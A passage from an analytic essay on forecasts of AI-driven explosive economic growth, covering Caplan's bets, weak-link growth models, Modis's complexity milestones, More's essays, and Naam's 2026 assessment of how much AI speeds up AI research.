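| 3% | 1.8 | Caplan wins | Caplan wins |
| 6% | 3.2 | Caplan wins | Caplan wins |
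| 8% | 4.7 | Karnofsky wins | Caplan wins |
| 25% | 87 | Karnofsky wins | Caplan wins |
| 35% | 404 | Karnofsky wins | Barnett wins |

Caplan could therefore win both bets even if growth doubled, and could win against Barnett even if the world had become almost unrecognisable. Winning would show that growth had not exploded, but not that it had continued at its old rate. Karnofsky could also win because of a catastrophe, which would not be evidence of rapid progress.

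Other people have since bet on an earlier date. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in August, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US output per head rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not be enough.

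### Two per cent a year since 1870

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a rate that multiplies income almost twentyfold in 150 years. The economist Charles Jones drew attention to this record in a 2026 paper, which Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, and some of them made research itself more productive, but none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

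According to Jones, an ordinary desktop machine has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed near 2%. This is the best evidence for Caplan's view that AI will resemble earlier inventions. But Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in England and Western Europe has been less steady, so the constant rate is partly specific to the US.

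Jones explains the small effect of computing through weak links. If production needs many inputs that cannot easily replace one another, the scarcest ones limit output. Making all software free would help only modestly, because spending on software is about 2% of the US economy. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by just 19%.

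The standard formula for combining such inputs shows what this figure depends on. Suppose a share s of inputs becomes unlimited and free while the rest stay fixed. Output is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. The formula holds for values of σ between 0 and 1. With s at one half, a σ of 0.2 gives Jones's 19%.

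| Share of inputs that becomes free | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.2) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 |

Spread over twenty years, a 19% rise adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and a doubling adds about 3.5. The remaining inputs matter most near the end. With σ at 0.5, going from 90% to 99% raises output another tenfold. Caplan's bottlenecks are weak links of this kind, so his argument is strong as long as people still have to do some essential tasks, but it weakens quickly if machines can take over the last of them.

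Economists who emphasise weak links can make very low forecasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Many AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years. Coey attributes most of this gap to how seriously each side takes weak links.

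### More researchers for the same growth

Maintaining the steady 2% growth also took rapidly increasing effort. Davidson reports that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while output per head has grown at a constant rate. Economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, meaning that each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last.

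In the simplest version of this account, technology A improves at the rate

g = cR/A^β

where R is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For g to stay constant, R must grow β times as fast as A. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology improves by 2%, β is 2. If growth in the number of researchers then falls to 1%, technology will eventually improve by only 0.5% a year.

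Davidson expects the number of researchers to grow more slowly as population growth declines, and he considers stagnation in this century highly plausible. AI could contribute enormously to research and still only keep growth at 2%. This would fit the past, when new research tools may have prevented a slowdown rather than caused an acceleration.

### Kurzweil's forecast and the latest figures

Kurzweil expected computing to visibly raise economic growth. In the January 2001 version of *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that the US economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then treated as the limit. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), takes this to mean that growth should have reached at least 3.5% from about 2002. Between then and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of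 the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Kurzweil gave no start date in the passage, so this test depends partly on how FAI reads him. But he claimed in the same essay that recessions would probably be short and shallow, and that the underlying growth rate would keep rising exponentially. About seven years later, the United States entered a long recession, its deepest since the 1930s, and its growth rate showed no upward trend. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints.

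In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He argued that official figures miss most of the value of free digital products. For example, if Americans' time on social media is worth at least the minimum wage, it was worth more than $1 trillion a year by 2019, while the advertising revenue that counts towards output was about $36 billion.

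Even if this estimate is right, the gain is too small to support the forecast. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US output in 2019. If all of that value had appeared within fifteen years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The true gain is probably smaller, since people used to spend some of those hours watching television, much of which was also free. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that each improvement in computing is worth less to users than the one before.

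Recent figures do not show a break with the past. US output grew by roughly 2.0–2.5% in 2025, according to Levanon in *Economic Outlook*, while the number of jobs barely rose, so output per worker must have grown by about 2%. Some of the growth in output came from spending on data centres, which reflects the construction of AI systems and not their effect on other work. In January 2026 FAI noted that growth had been above 3.5% in most quarters under the Trump administration, but weaker quarters can lower the annual figure.

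FAI also asked how fast growth must be to count as evidence of a new era. The businessman Elon Musk had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at an annual rate of 10% would lie far outside the normal range. A quarter at 5% would not, so it would provide little evidence either way. The sample is short and includes the recovery from the pandemic, so the normal range is probably too wide.

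### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Over the longer record, however, growth has accelerated. In the data Davidson uses, growth of gross world product first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. His colleague David Roodman found that the figures back to 10,000 BCE are fitted well by a power law, a hyperbolic type of curve, which reaches infinity in 2047.

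The steady 2% is the growth rate of output per head in the leading economy, while world product also rises with population and as poorer countries catch up. But population is only part of the explanation, because growth in output per head also accelerated over the centuries in several rich countries before levelling off. Estimates for the distant past are also much less reliable than modern statistics.

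World output has already left the accelerating path. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the next took about 500. If the time had shrunk by the same factor again, growth would have reached 30% around 1940. Roodman's curve allows more time but also overpredicts growth. On such a curve, the growth rate equals a constant divided by the years left until output becomes infinite. The growth rates in 5000 BCE and 1400 both imply a constant of about 2, which gives growth of about 9.5% in 2026, compared with an actual rate of about 3%.

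The forecast therefore depends largely on the period chosen. On a logarithmic graph, US output per head since 1870 follows a straight line, which if extended would reach a little over four times the present level in 2100. When the data start in 10,000 BCE, the line bends upwards and implies explosive growth within decades. Even within the modern period, the forecast depends on the type of curve used. Modis fitted an S-curve to US output and predicted a slowdown.

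Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the long record for distant dates. This is a reasonable compromise, but a forecaster cannot tell from the data alone when to start favoring the long record, and would also need to know why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating.

Hanson sees the same history as a series of steady eras separated by jumps. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he estimates that the last two jumps, to farming and to industry, each made growth 60 to 250 times faster. If the factor was 60 for industry and 250 for farming, the economy doubled about every 15 years in the modern era, every 900 years in the farming era and every 225,000 years in the forager era.

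Hanson wrote that another jump of similar size would make the world economy double in a week to a month. His own factors give a slower result, since a doubling time of 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. Either rate would be far above the threshold for explosive growth. The timing is even less certain. In his 1998 essay, Hanson expected the change to a faster mode in roughly another century and a half.

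Caplan thought this argument had "no appeal at all", since almost all fantastic claims are false. Two jumps are too few to predict the size of a third, and Hanson himself called the pattern a weak clue. But an observer in 1700 could have used Caplan's reasoning to dismiss a prediction that the economy would one day double every 15 years. The history of growth makes a third jump less fantastic than Caplan suggests, though it does not make one likely.

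### How AI could restart the acceleration

Davidson explains both records with much the same loop between population and invention that Korotayev uses. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth then stopped accelerating, as this account implies. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, higher output would again lead to more researchers, because people could spend it on building more AI.

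A minimal version of the argument starts with an economy in which machines can do all the work. Output Y is then

Y = AK

where K is the number of machines and A is the level of technology. In an ordinary economy, extra machines become less useful because there are not enough workers to run them. Here they do not, because the machines are also the workers. If people invest a share s of output in new machines, and wear and tear is ignored, K grows at the rate sA. Better technology now raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in an ordinary economy it raises only the level of output.

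Suppose that the number of AI researchers also rises in proportion to output, and that ideas get harder to find as before, with difficulty β. The rate at which technology improves then approaches sA/β, so that

A′ = (s/β)A²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth. When ideas are harder to find, the explosion comes later but still happens. For example, if the stock of machines is growing by 10% a year when the economy joins this path, the formula reaches infinity after 20 years when β is 2 and after 40 years when β is 4.

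The argument therefore depends mainly on whether machines can replace people in every task. If people were still needed for one essential task that nothing else could easily replace, the weak-link formula would apply, and output would approach a limit unless people became more productive at that task. Land, energy and raw materials could set similar limits even with full automation. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

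He also found a survey in which experts expected output per head to grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. The survey is weaker evidence for the standard forecast than it appears, because the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They were also shown growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer record, and they weren't asked about explosive growth or AI.

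In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and slow automation. They tentatively find most of these unlikely to be decisive, and they consider explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. But they do not think anyone can be highly confident of it yet. They are unsure how strictly governments will regulate AI and how severe the physical bottlenecks will be, the two obstacles Caplan stresses most. They are also unsure how fast automation could happen and how much superhuman abilities would be worth.

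FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* regards both this study and Davidson's as useful thought experiments with limited methods. It also quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has enough of the resources people now use to support an economy 30 times as large. World output would reach that size after a century of growth at 3.5% a year, so his objection also applies to steady growth, which would just take longer to reach the limit.

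Estimates differ widely on how likely explosive growth would be if AI automated the vast majority of the tasks people do today. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant puts the chance at 65%. The other puts it at 10% to 20%, although he thinks growth will very likely pick up. Neither estimate is based on similar past events, because no economy has ever automated most of its work in this way.

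Growth could also rise well above its historical rate before automation is complete. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which world output grows by 12% a year when machines can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth is this fast even when the simulations allow for uncertain investors and for workers who take time to change jobs. Jones's estimate of 19% for half of all inputs is far lower, partly because it is a single rise in output from a fixed change, while Epoch AI's simulated economy is still automating and investing. Twelve or thirteen years of growth at 12% would quadruple world output. Caplan would then lose his bet with Karnofsky, but he could still win the one with Barnett.

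## Modis and More return to their forecasts, 2020 to 2025

Caplan's bets set a measure and a deadline for deciding who wins. Theodore Modis and Max More had set no such terms for their forecasts, so when they returned to them in the 2020s, they had to judge the results themselves. Modis at least had dates from his curves to check.

### The milestones that did not come

In a 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared his two curves from 2002 with what had happened since. The exponential curve had implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033. He took this as confirmation that the concept of a Singularity is unnecessary. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, first published in a journal in 2022, Modis (2024) added the two milestones the exponential curve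 had implied for 2020 and 2021, which brought the number of missed milestones to five.

People do not agree on what a milestone is, which weakens the five misses as evidence. In 2002 Modis had worked mostly from other people's lists, but for the years after 2000 he relied on his own judgement. He wrote that there had been many small milestones in the past 25 years, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He gave no threshold that an event had to pass to count as a milestone.

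A reader could reject the smartphone on the same grounds, as a handier way of using the Internet, and could reject deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI, because most people had yet to feel its effects in 2020. Someone else could just as reasonably accept both as milestones that fit the exponential's early dates. Modis's milestone of around 1900 includes the car and the aeroplane, which took much longer than the smartphone to reach most people. The first iPhone went on sale in 2007, a year before the exponential's first date, and deep learning was transforming image and speech recognition by 2015.

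The exponential was also easy to refute. Its last two predicted milestones fall in 2020 and 2021, and hardly anyone would claim that developments as important as the Internet occurred in both years. Korotayev's hyperbola, fitted to the same milestones, predicts only two new ones by 2021, in about 2012 and 2020. The missing milestones are therefore strong evidence against the curve Modis chose to test, but weaker evidence against acceleration in general.

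Modis's own forecast specified little apart from its date. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and later added NASA's planned human mission to Mars. He also recalled that Paul Boyer's list had ended with two undated future events, in which human activities first devastate other species and the environment, and humans then disappear. Modis thought some scientists might find these more plausible for 2033 and 2078 than an approaching Singularity.

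### Coffee, dice and the physics of a peak

The 2022 paper also offered a physical reason for expecting a peak. Modis defines entropy as the information content of a system, and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time. On these definitions, he argues, complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

C = dS/dt

Here C is complexity, S is entropy and t is time. In a closed system entropy rises towards a maximum, and if it follows an S-curve, complexity rises and then falls. The physicist Sean Carroll's example is a cup of coffee with cream, which is easy to describe when the cream lies on top or has fully mixed in, but hard to describe while the two swirl together. Modis adds a die thrown for centuries. As its corners wear down, it gains a seventh way to land, on a rounded corner, and its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Eventually it wears into a sphere that always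 lands the same way.

Modis acknowledges that the equation follows from his choice of definitions and does not hold for every system. A bigger difficulty is that the human world, unlike the cup, isn't a closed system. The Earth receives energy from the Sun, which by Modis's own figure will last another 5.5 billion years. Complexity may have to fall eventually, but the analogy doesn't show whether that will happen in 2050 or in a billion years, so the date of the peak still comes entirely from the milestones.

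In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire also expects a slowdown, but he bases it on the hyperbolic trend, which he thinks will break down as the one in world population did. He suggests that the timing may depend on resources, and imagines an industrial revolution without fossil fuels, which he thinks drove much of the acceleration of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. If he is right, nobody can find the peak from the shape of the curve alone. He also sees some benefits in slower change, such as less stress and more time to test new technology before people depend on it, whereas Modis fears that people will do less well once complexity declines.

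### AI as the fourteenth milestone

For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Complexity* in 2025, Modis drew up a new list of milestones that covers only human history. The first is the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago, and the fourteenth is AI, dated to 2023. The twelve in between are *Homo sapiens* and spoken language; burial of the dead; rock art; agriculture and the first cities; the wheel and writing; classical thought; zero and decimals; the Renaissance; the industrial revolution; modern physics; nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor; and the Internet and the human genome. Dropping the Big Bang and the dinosaurs makes little difference to the fit, because by his formula everything before the Renaissance added very little complexity.

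The list is based on 128 dates. Three of its sources come from the 2002 study: Carl Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list and one that Modis had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. ChatGPT supplied another 25 milestones, which Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions, and he took their silence on the rest of the list as approval. The three older sources predate the arrival of AI in 2023, so the case for placing it beside the printing press depends on Modis, ChatGPT and a few correspondents.

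Modis still uses his 2002 formula, in which a milestone adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. He cannot calculate how much complexity AI adds until he knows when the fifteenth milestone arrives, so for now he estimates it from the fitted curve. He expects the next milestone in 2052 based on all 128 dates, or in 2050 based on only the 56 "major" dates, which mark events that his sources mention at least twice.

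Modis's ranking of AI against the Internet depends on the same two dates and does not consider what AI systems can do. The Internet milestone in 1995 and the AI milestone in 2023 are 28 years apart, so AI adds more complexity than the Internet only if the next milestone comes before 2051. A small change in the forecast can therefore reverse the ranking. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis expected the next milestone around 2052 and ranked AI somewhat below the Internet. In 2025 he ranked it slightly above, and in 2026, with a forecast of about 2050, he again expected it to exceed the Internet.

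Modis published the constants of his curve for the major dates, so readers can compare the gaps on the curve with those on his list.

| Milestone at the start of the gap | Years to the next, on the list | Years to the next, on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance (1513) | 287 | 318 |
| Industrial revolution (1800) | 103 | 149 |
| Modern physics (1903) | 46 | 74 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (1949) | 46 | 42 |
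| Internet, human genome (1995) | 28 | 29 |
| AI (2023) | unknown | 27 |
| Next milestone (2050) | unknown | 35 |
| The one after (2085) | unknown | 57 |

The list shows no slowdown. Its last three gaps are 46, 46 and 28 years, so adding AI makes change look faster. On the new curve, the shortest gap is the one now under way, and the gaps start to lengthen only after 2050. On the 2002 curve, the shortest gap was also the one then under way, the 38 years that began in 1995. Modis originally dated the peak to 1990. The same method applied to the new curve gives about 2015, a shift of 25 years after 23 years of further work.

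Modis thinks the new fit supports his old conclusion. The new bell curve is about as wide as the old one, and the Internet falls just before the peak instead of at it. He reports that the curve fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.98, but this time he gives no score for an exponential, so readers cannot tell whether the logistic curve still fits better.

Modis also looks for support in population. According to his fitted curve, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak in complexity when both are plotted by calendar year. A newborn needs roughly that long to grow up and start contributing. Modis cautions that the match does not prove a causal link. The size of the lag also depends on how population growth is measured. LePoire notes that the percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at about 2.2% a year, and 25 years after that would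 be around 1990.

### Whether AI fits the 2033 forecast

Modis dates the arrival of AI to 2023, ten years before the logistic curve predicted. The exponential curve did worse. Its first date was off by about 15 years, and the next four milestones it predicted never appeared. AI was also among the candidates Modis had named in advance. He compares his method with the intuition of other forecasters, including Kurzweil, who expected AI by 2029. That is closer to 2023 than the logistic curve's date of 2033, but Kurzweil meant a machine that could do anything a human can, which is a much higher standard.

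The ten-year error depends on the date of the milestone, and that date is questionable. Modis's full description of the fourteenth milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". In the same paper he quotes the doubts he expressed in 2012 about Facebook's lasting importance. He also argues that people recognised most milestones instantly, yet in 2020, when social media and big data were already widespread, he reported that no milestone had occurred.

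For earlier clusters, he averages the dates of the events they contain. If he had done the same here, with illustrative dates of 2008 for social media, 2012 for big data and 2023 for AI, the average would have been about 2014. That is six years after the exponential's first date, 19 years before the logistic's and within about two years of Korotayev's. The choice of date within a single cluster can therefore decide which curve comes closest.

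Counting AI as a milestone also changed Modis's forecast. AI fits his general picture of one great milestone every few decades, but it came 28 years after the Internet instead of the 38 he had expected, and including this shorter gap moved the later milestones closer. In the 2022 paper, the second milestone after the Internet was due in 2078, the third in 2146 and the fourth in 2270. The 2025 paper puts them in 2050–2052, 2085–2092 and 2142–2163.

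### More's brakes

Modis ends the 2025 paper by recommending that people slow down so that complexity declines more gently. He sees minimalism, slow living and the degrowth movement as possible signs that society is already trying to do this without realising it. More has little sympathy for such ideas. In 2024 he published an essay called "Limits of Limits to Growth" in his newsletter, Extropic Thoughts, with a subtitle about the "fatal flaws in Malthusian thinking". He expects that obstacles will slow progress, but he does not want less of it.

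More returned to the Singularity there in a numbered series. The first part, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", came out on 22 June 2025, and the second, "The Non-Singular Singularity", on 24 August.

More's first essay seems to consist largely of his earlier arguments. He again expects a surge, slowed by economic, organisational and psychological obstacles. He reuses his 2002 example of customer-relationship software, which now fails because salespeople do not trust one another enough to share leads. He also repeats his doubt that human-level AI would lead immediately to superhuman AI. *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, a reply to the 1998 discussion, already quotes that doubt.

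He now gives more weight to trust in AI and to differences between countries' rules, which could split the market for AI systems. Such differences probably slow adoption more than invention, because a developer can move research to a country with looser rules, but a hospital or bank has to follow the rules where its patients or customers live. If so, national regulation would do little to delay the first superintelligence but would delay its effects much more.

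### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The complaint in the August essay's title goes back at least to 2012, when 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* quoted More as finding the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", because the idea seemed to assume that many different technologies would take off at the same pace. He thought a surge was more likely, and that it might trail off. In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, the surge had been a period in which progress kept accelerating. A surge that trails off looks more like one of Modis's S-curves, though More gave it no ceiling or date.

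In the August essay, More uses separate abbreviations for three things people call the Singularity: AC for accelerating change, IE for an intelligence explosion and PH, apparently for a horizon beyond which prediction fails. These match the three main groups in Sandberg's survey, and More had drawn a similar distinction in 2002 between a surge, a runaway and a wall. Solar prices illustrate the difference, since they fell rapidly without an intelligence explosion and Naam still made forecasts.

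More then asks whether people should expect an intelligence explosion once they have human-level or superhuman AI, and whether they can do anything to keep change accelerating while avoiding the explosion and the horizon. His earlier work had mostly left these questions aside. The brakes he described in 1998 and 2002 were obstacles that would slow progress whether or not anyone wanted them to, but here he considers whether people could choose the kind of progress they get. They would need a way to speed up medicine or energy research while restraining AI systems that design their successors, and these overlap wherever the same general-purpose models do the research and design their successors.

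Comments under the essay suggest that it also questions whether large language models are a path to human-level AI, a doubt that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long expressed. If they are not, an intelligence explosion is further away than their recent progress suggests, but it could still be fast when it comes.

### The missing acceleration

One reader asked More whether technological change was really accelerating. The reader argued that daily life had changed at least as much between 1925 and 1975, with radio, television, air conditioning and household appliances, as in the following fifty years, with the personal computer, the Internet and the smartphone. US productivity growth had also slowed, from 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year) to 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year). Within the later period, it slowed from 39% between 1990 and 2005 (about 2.2% a year)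 to 21% between 2005 and 2020 (about 1.3% a year).

The reader went too far in claiming that, for any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, productivity always grew faster in the earlier one. Together, these figures imply that productivity rose by only about 6% between 1985 and 1990, or 1.25% a year. Growth averaged 2.2% over the next fifteen years, so it must have sped up in at least one of the next three five-year periods. This fits More's 2002 observation that the effect of computers on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s. Still, the speed-up was temporary, and the reader was right about the longer trend.

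In a reply that appears to be his, More concedes most of the point. He thinks overall technological change would be hard to measure, and that recent decades do little to support the Singularity as a smooth exponential. He agrees that there is no trend towards faster economic growth. He adds that AI might change this, but he has seen no sign of it so far. He also points out that many people who expect a Singularity expect it to break the trend rather than continue it.

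The concession weakens Kurzweil's case more than More's, since More never expected inventions to affect the economy quickly. But in 2002 he had described progress as already accelerating towards the surge. Without that acceleration, the forecast depends on AI speeding up economic growth, which electricity and computers did not do. Decades of steady growth are also compatible with a break in the trend next year, so the economic record is less useful as a test, and evidence for the break would have to come from AI itself.

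### What would count against each forecast

The date of Modis's next milestone cannot show whether progress is slowing or keeping a steady pace. If every gap from now on lasted 28 years, like the last one, the next milestone would come in 2051, in the middle of his range. The second would come in 2079, compared with 2085–2092 on his curves, but he dates milestones too loosely for that difference to settle the question. The third would be the first to clearly distinguish the two, since it would come in 2107 at a steady pace and in 2142–2163 on his curves.

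Acceleration could prove Modis wrong much sooner. If the gaps between milestones halved, the next two would come in 2037 and 2044. Two turning points on the scale of the Internet before 2045 would contradict his forecast, if people who did not know the forecast had picked and dated them. A single early milestone would probably not be enough, because he has already refitted his curve to accommodate one.

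More's forecast could fail in two ways. His brakes would have failed if a human-level AI led to a far superior one within weeks and the economy then changed just as quickly. His surge would have failed to arrive if machines that outperform people at most kinds of work were in wide use for several decades and output per head in the leading economies still grew by only 2% a year. Today's steady growth is only slight evidence against him, since in 2002 he allowed until 2100. AI research could provide evidence sooner. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that researchers disagree about how much AI systems already speed up the development of their successors.

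## Ramez Naam in September 2026: how strongly AI speeds up AI research

In 2014 Ramez Naam had to assume how much harder each smarter machine would be to build. By September 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI systems did, and Naam used them in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay for Noahpinion. He estimated that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he adds that forecasters have often underestimated it and that he could be doing the same.

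The essay claims that AI systems are a long way from doing research without people. It also claims that even if they could, the result would probably not be runaway progress. The first claim is easier to check because it concerns tasks that people at AI companies already give to their models.

### Five types of self-improvement

Naam divides self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 give AI systems more and more autonomy, but each improvement is still harder to find than the last. In Type 5, the runaway case, each improvement makes the next one easier. Naam thinks companies have made real progress on Types 1 and 2, since AI helps their staff and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He sees no clear evidence yet of Type 3 and certainly none of Type 4, although the Chinese company Alibaba had just made strong claims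 about Type 3.

Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point. But he doubts that this will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough, because automating the researchers does not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

Naam also accepts that AI is already superhuman in a few narrow fields. Programs surpassed the best human players at chess and Go long ago, and he sees the same happening in the most formal parts of mathematics. In these fields, software can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. OpenAI had just announced an AI-generated proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But today's models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn from experience as they go, and fail at some tasks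 people find simple. He therefore does not expect superhuman mathematics to bring superhuman judgement everywhere else.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam compares the research record with two common measures of AI progress. The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people about three hours. For a 50% success rate, the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes that figure with METR's warning that it was near the limit of what the tasks could measure.

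The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model. It draws on more than 40 benchmarks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 458*. Among models that METR has tested, a rise of about five ECI points has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI puts the rise in ECI since late 2024 at 14 points a year, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Together, these figures imply that the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

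A straight line on the ECI therefore means exponential growth in the length of task that models can do, much as a straight line of Elo ratings means exponential growth in a chess program's odds of winning. If AI were speeding up its own development, the line should bend upwards. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls such a bend in benchmark results the clearest signal of an acceleration. He notes that Epoch AI sees one in early 2024, when a faster trend began. AI speeding up its own development is an unlikely cause of that bend, because AI systems did much less research then than they do now.

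Naam sees no sign of another bend. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure, but it covers a shorter period. A difference of that size could reflect the choice of dates.

### OpenAI's research tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI published a report on how AI was speeding up its research. The report grouped tasks by how long a person would need for them and gave the share that OpenAI's models completed with and without help. Naam notes that the models completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help. From January to July their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes, and their results in July were no better than over the whole period.

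In the same report OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible because the system often needs human help. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Naam found something similar at Anthropic, where AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

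METR's three hours is 12 times OpenAI's 15 minutes. Naam also estimated horizons for newer models from their ECI scores, and got about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes a fast takeoff, also predicted about 11 hours by July 2026. Four and 11 hours are 16 and 44 times the 15-minute research horizon. Naam grants that benchmark tasks differ from a researcher's daily work, but he thinks that difference can't explain such a large gap.

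Some of the gap probably comes from differences in whose working time is used to measure the tasks. METR's task lengths are based on a generally skilled programmer. Naam acknowledged that November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experts, a factor of ten would account for nearly all of the twelvefold gap with METR's measured result. A more than fourfold gap would remain with the 11-hour figures, but one of those is an extrapolation and the other comes from a scenario.

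Naam's November essay added data from Google, whose models had an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. He estimated OpenAI's at 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

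Longer tasks give a different impression of the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives these rates of unaided success:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. The success rate rose by 22 or 23 points between those months, which is equivalent to about two doublings of task length in seven months, or one every three to four months. This is at least as fast as the benchmark trend. This improvement does not show up in the 80% horizon, which depends on how reliably the models complete short tasks.

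The calculation is rough. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). People who learn what agents are good at will give them more suitable work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. They may also trust a better model with harder work, which lowers the success rate.

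Naam's choice of 80% makes sense for his first claim, because AI systems that did research alone would have to complete many tasks in a row, including projects that take people weeks or months, and errors would accumulate. If a model had an 86% chance of getting through each 15 minutes of work and the chances were independent, it would complete a four-hour task 9% of the time (0.86¹⁶) and an eight-hour task less than 1% of the time (0.86³²). OpenAI's agents did better than that even in March, probably because they catch some of their own mistakes. So this calculation overstates the difficulty of long tasks, but a 35% success rate on a day's work is still far too low for a project that lasts months.

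An agent does not need to be as reliable if a researcher checks its work every hour. AI can therefore speed up research long before it can do research alone, so a short time horizon does not prove that the feedback loop is weak.

Performance also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who handle pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. But Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex had suggested a change. These are two anecdotes,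 and other teams still credited people with every idea, but they matter because Naam thinks a runaway would require conceptual breakthroughs.

### What the extra activity produces

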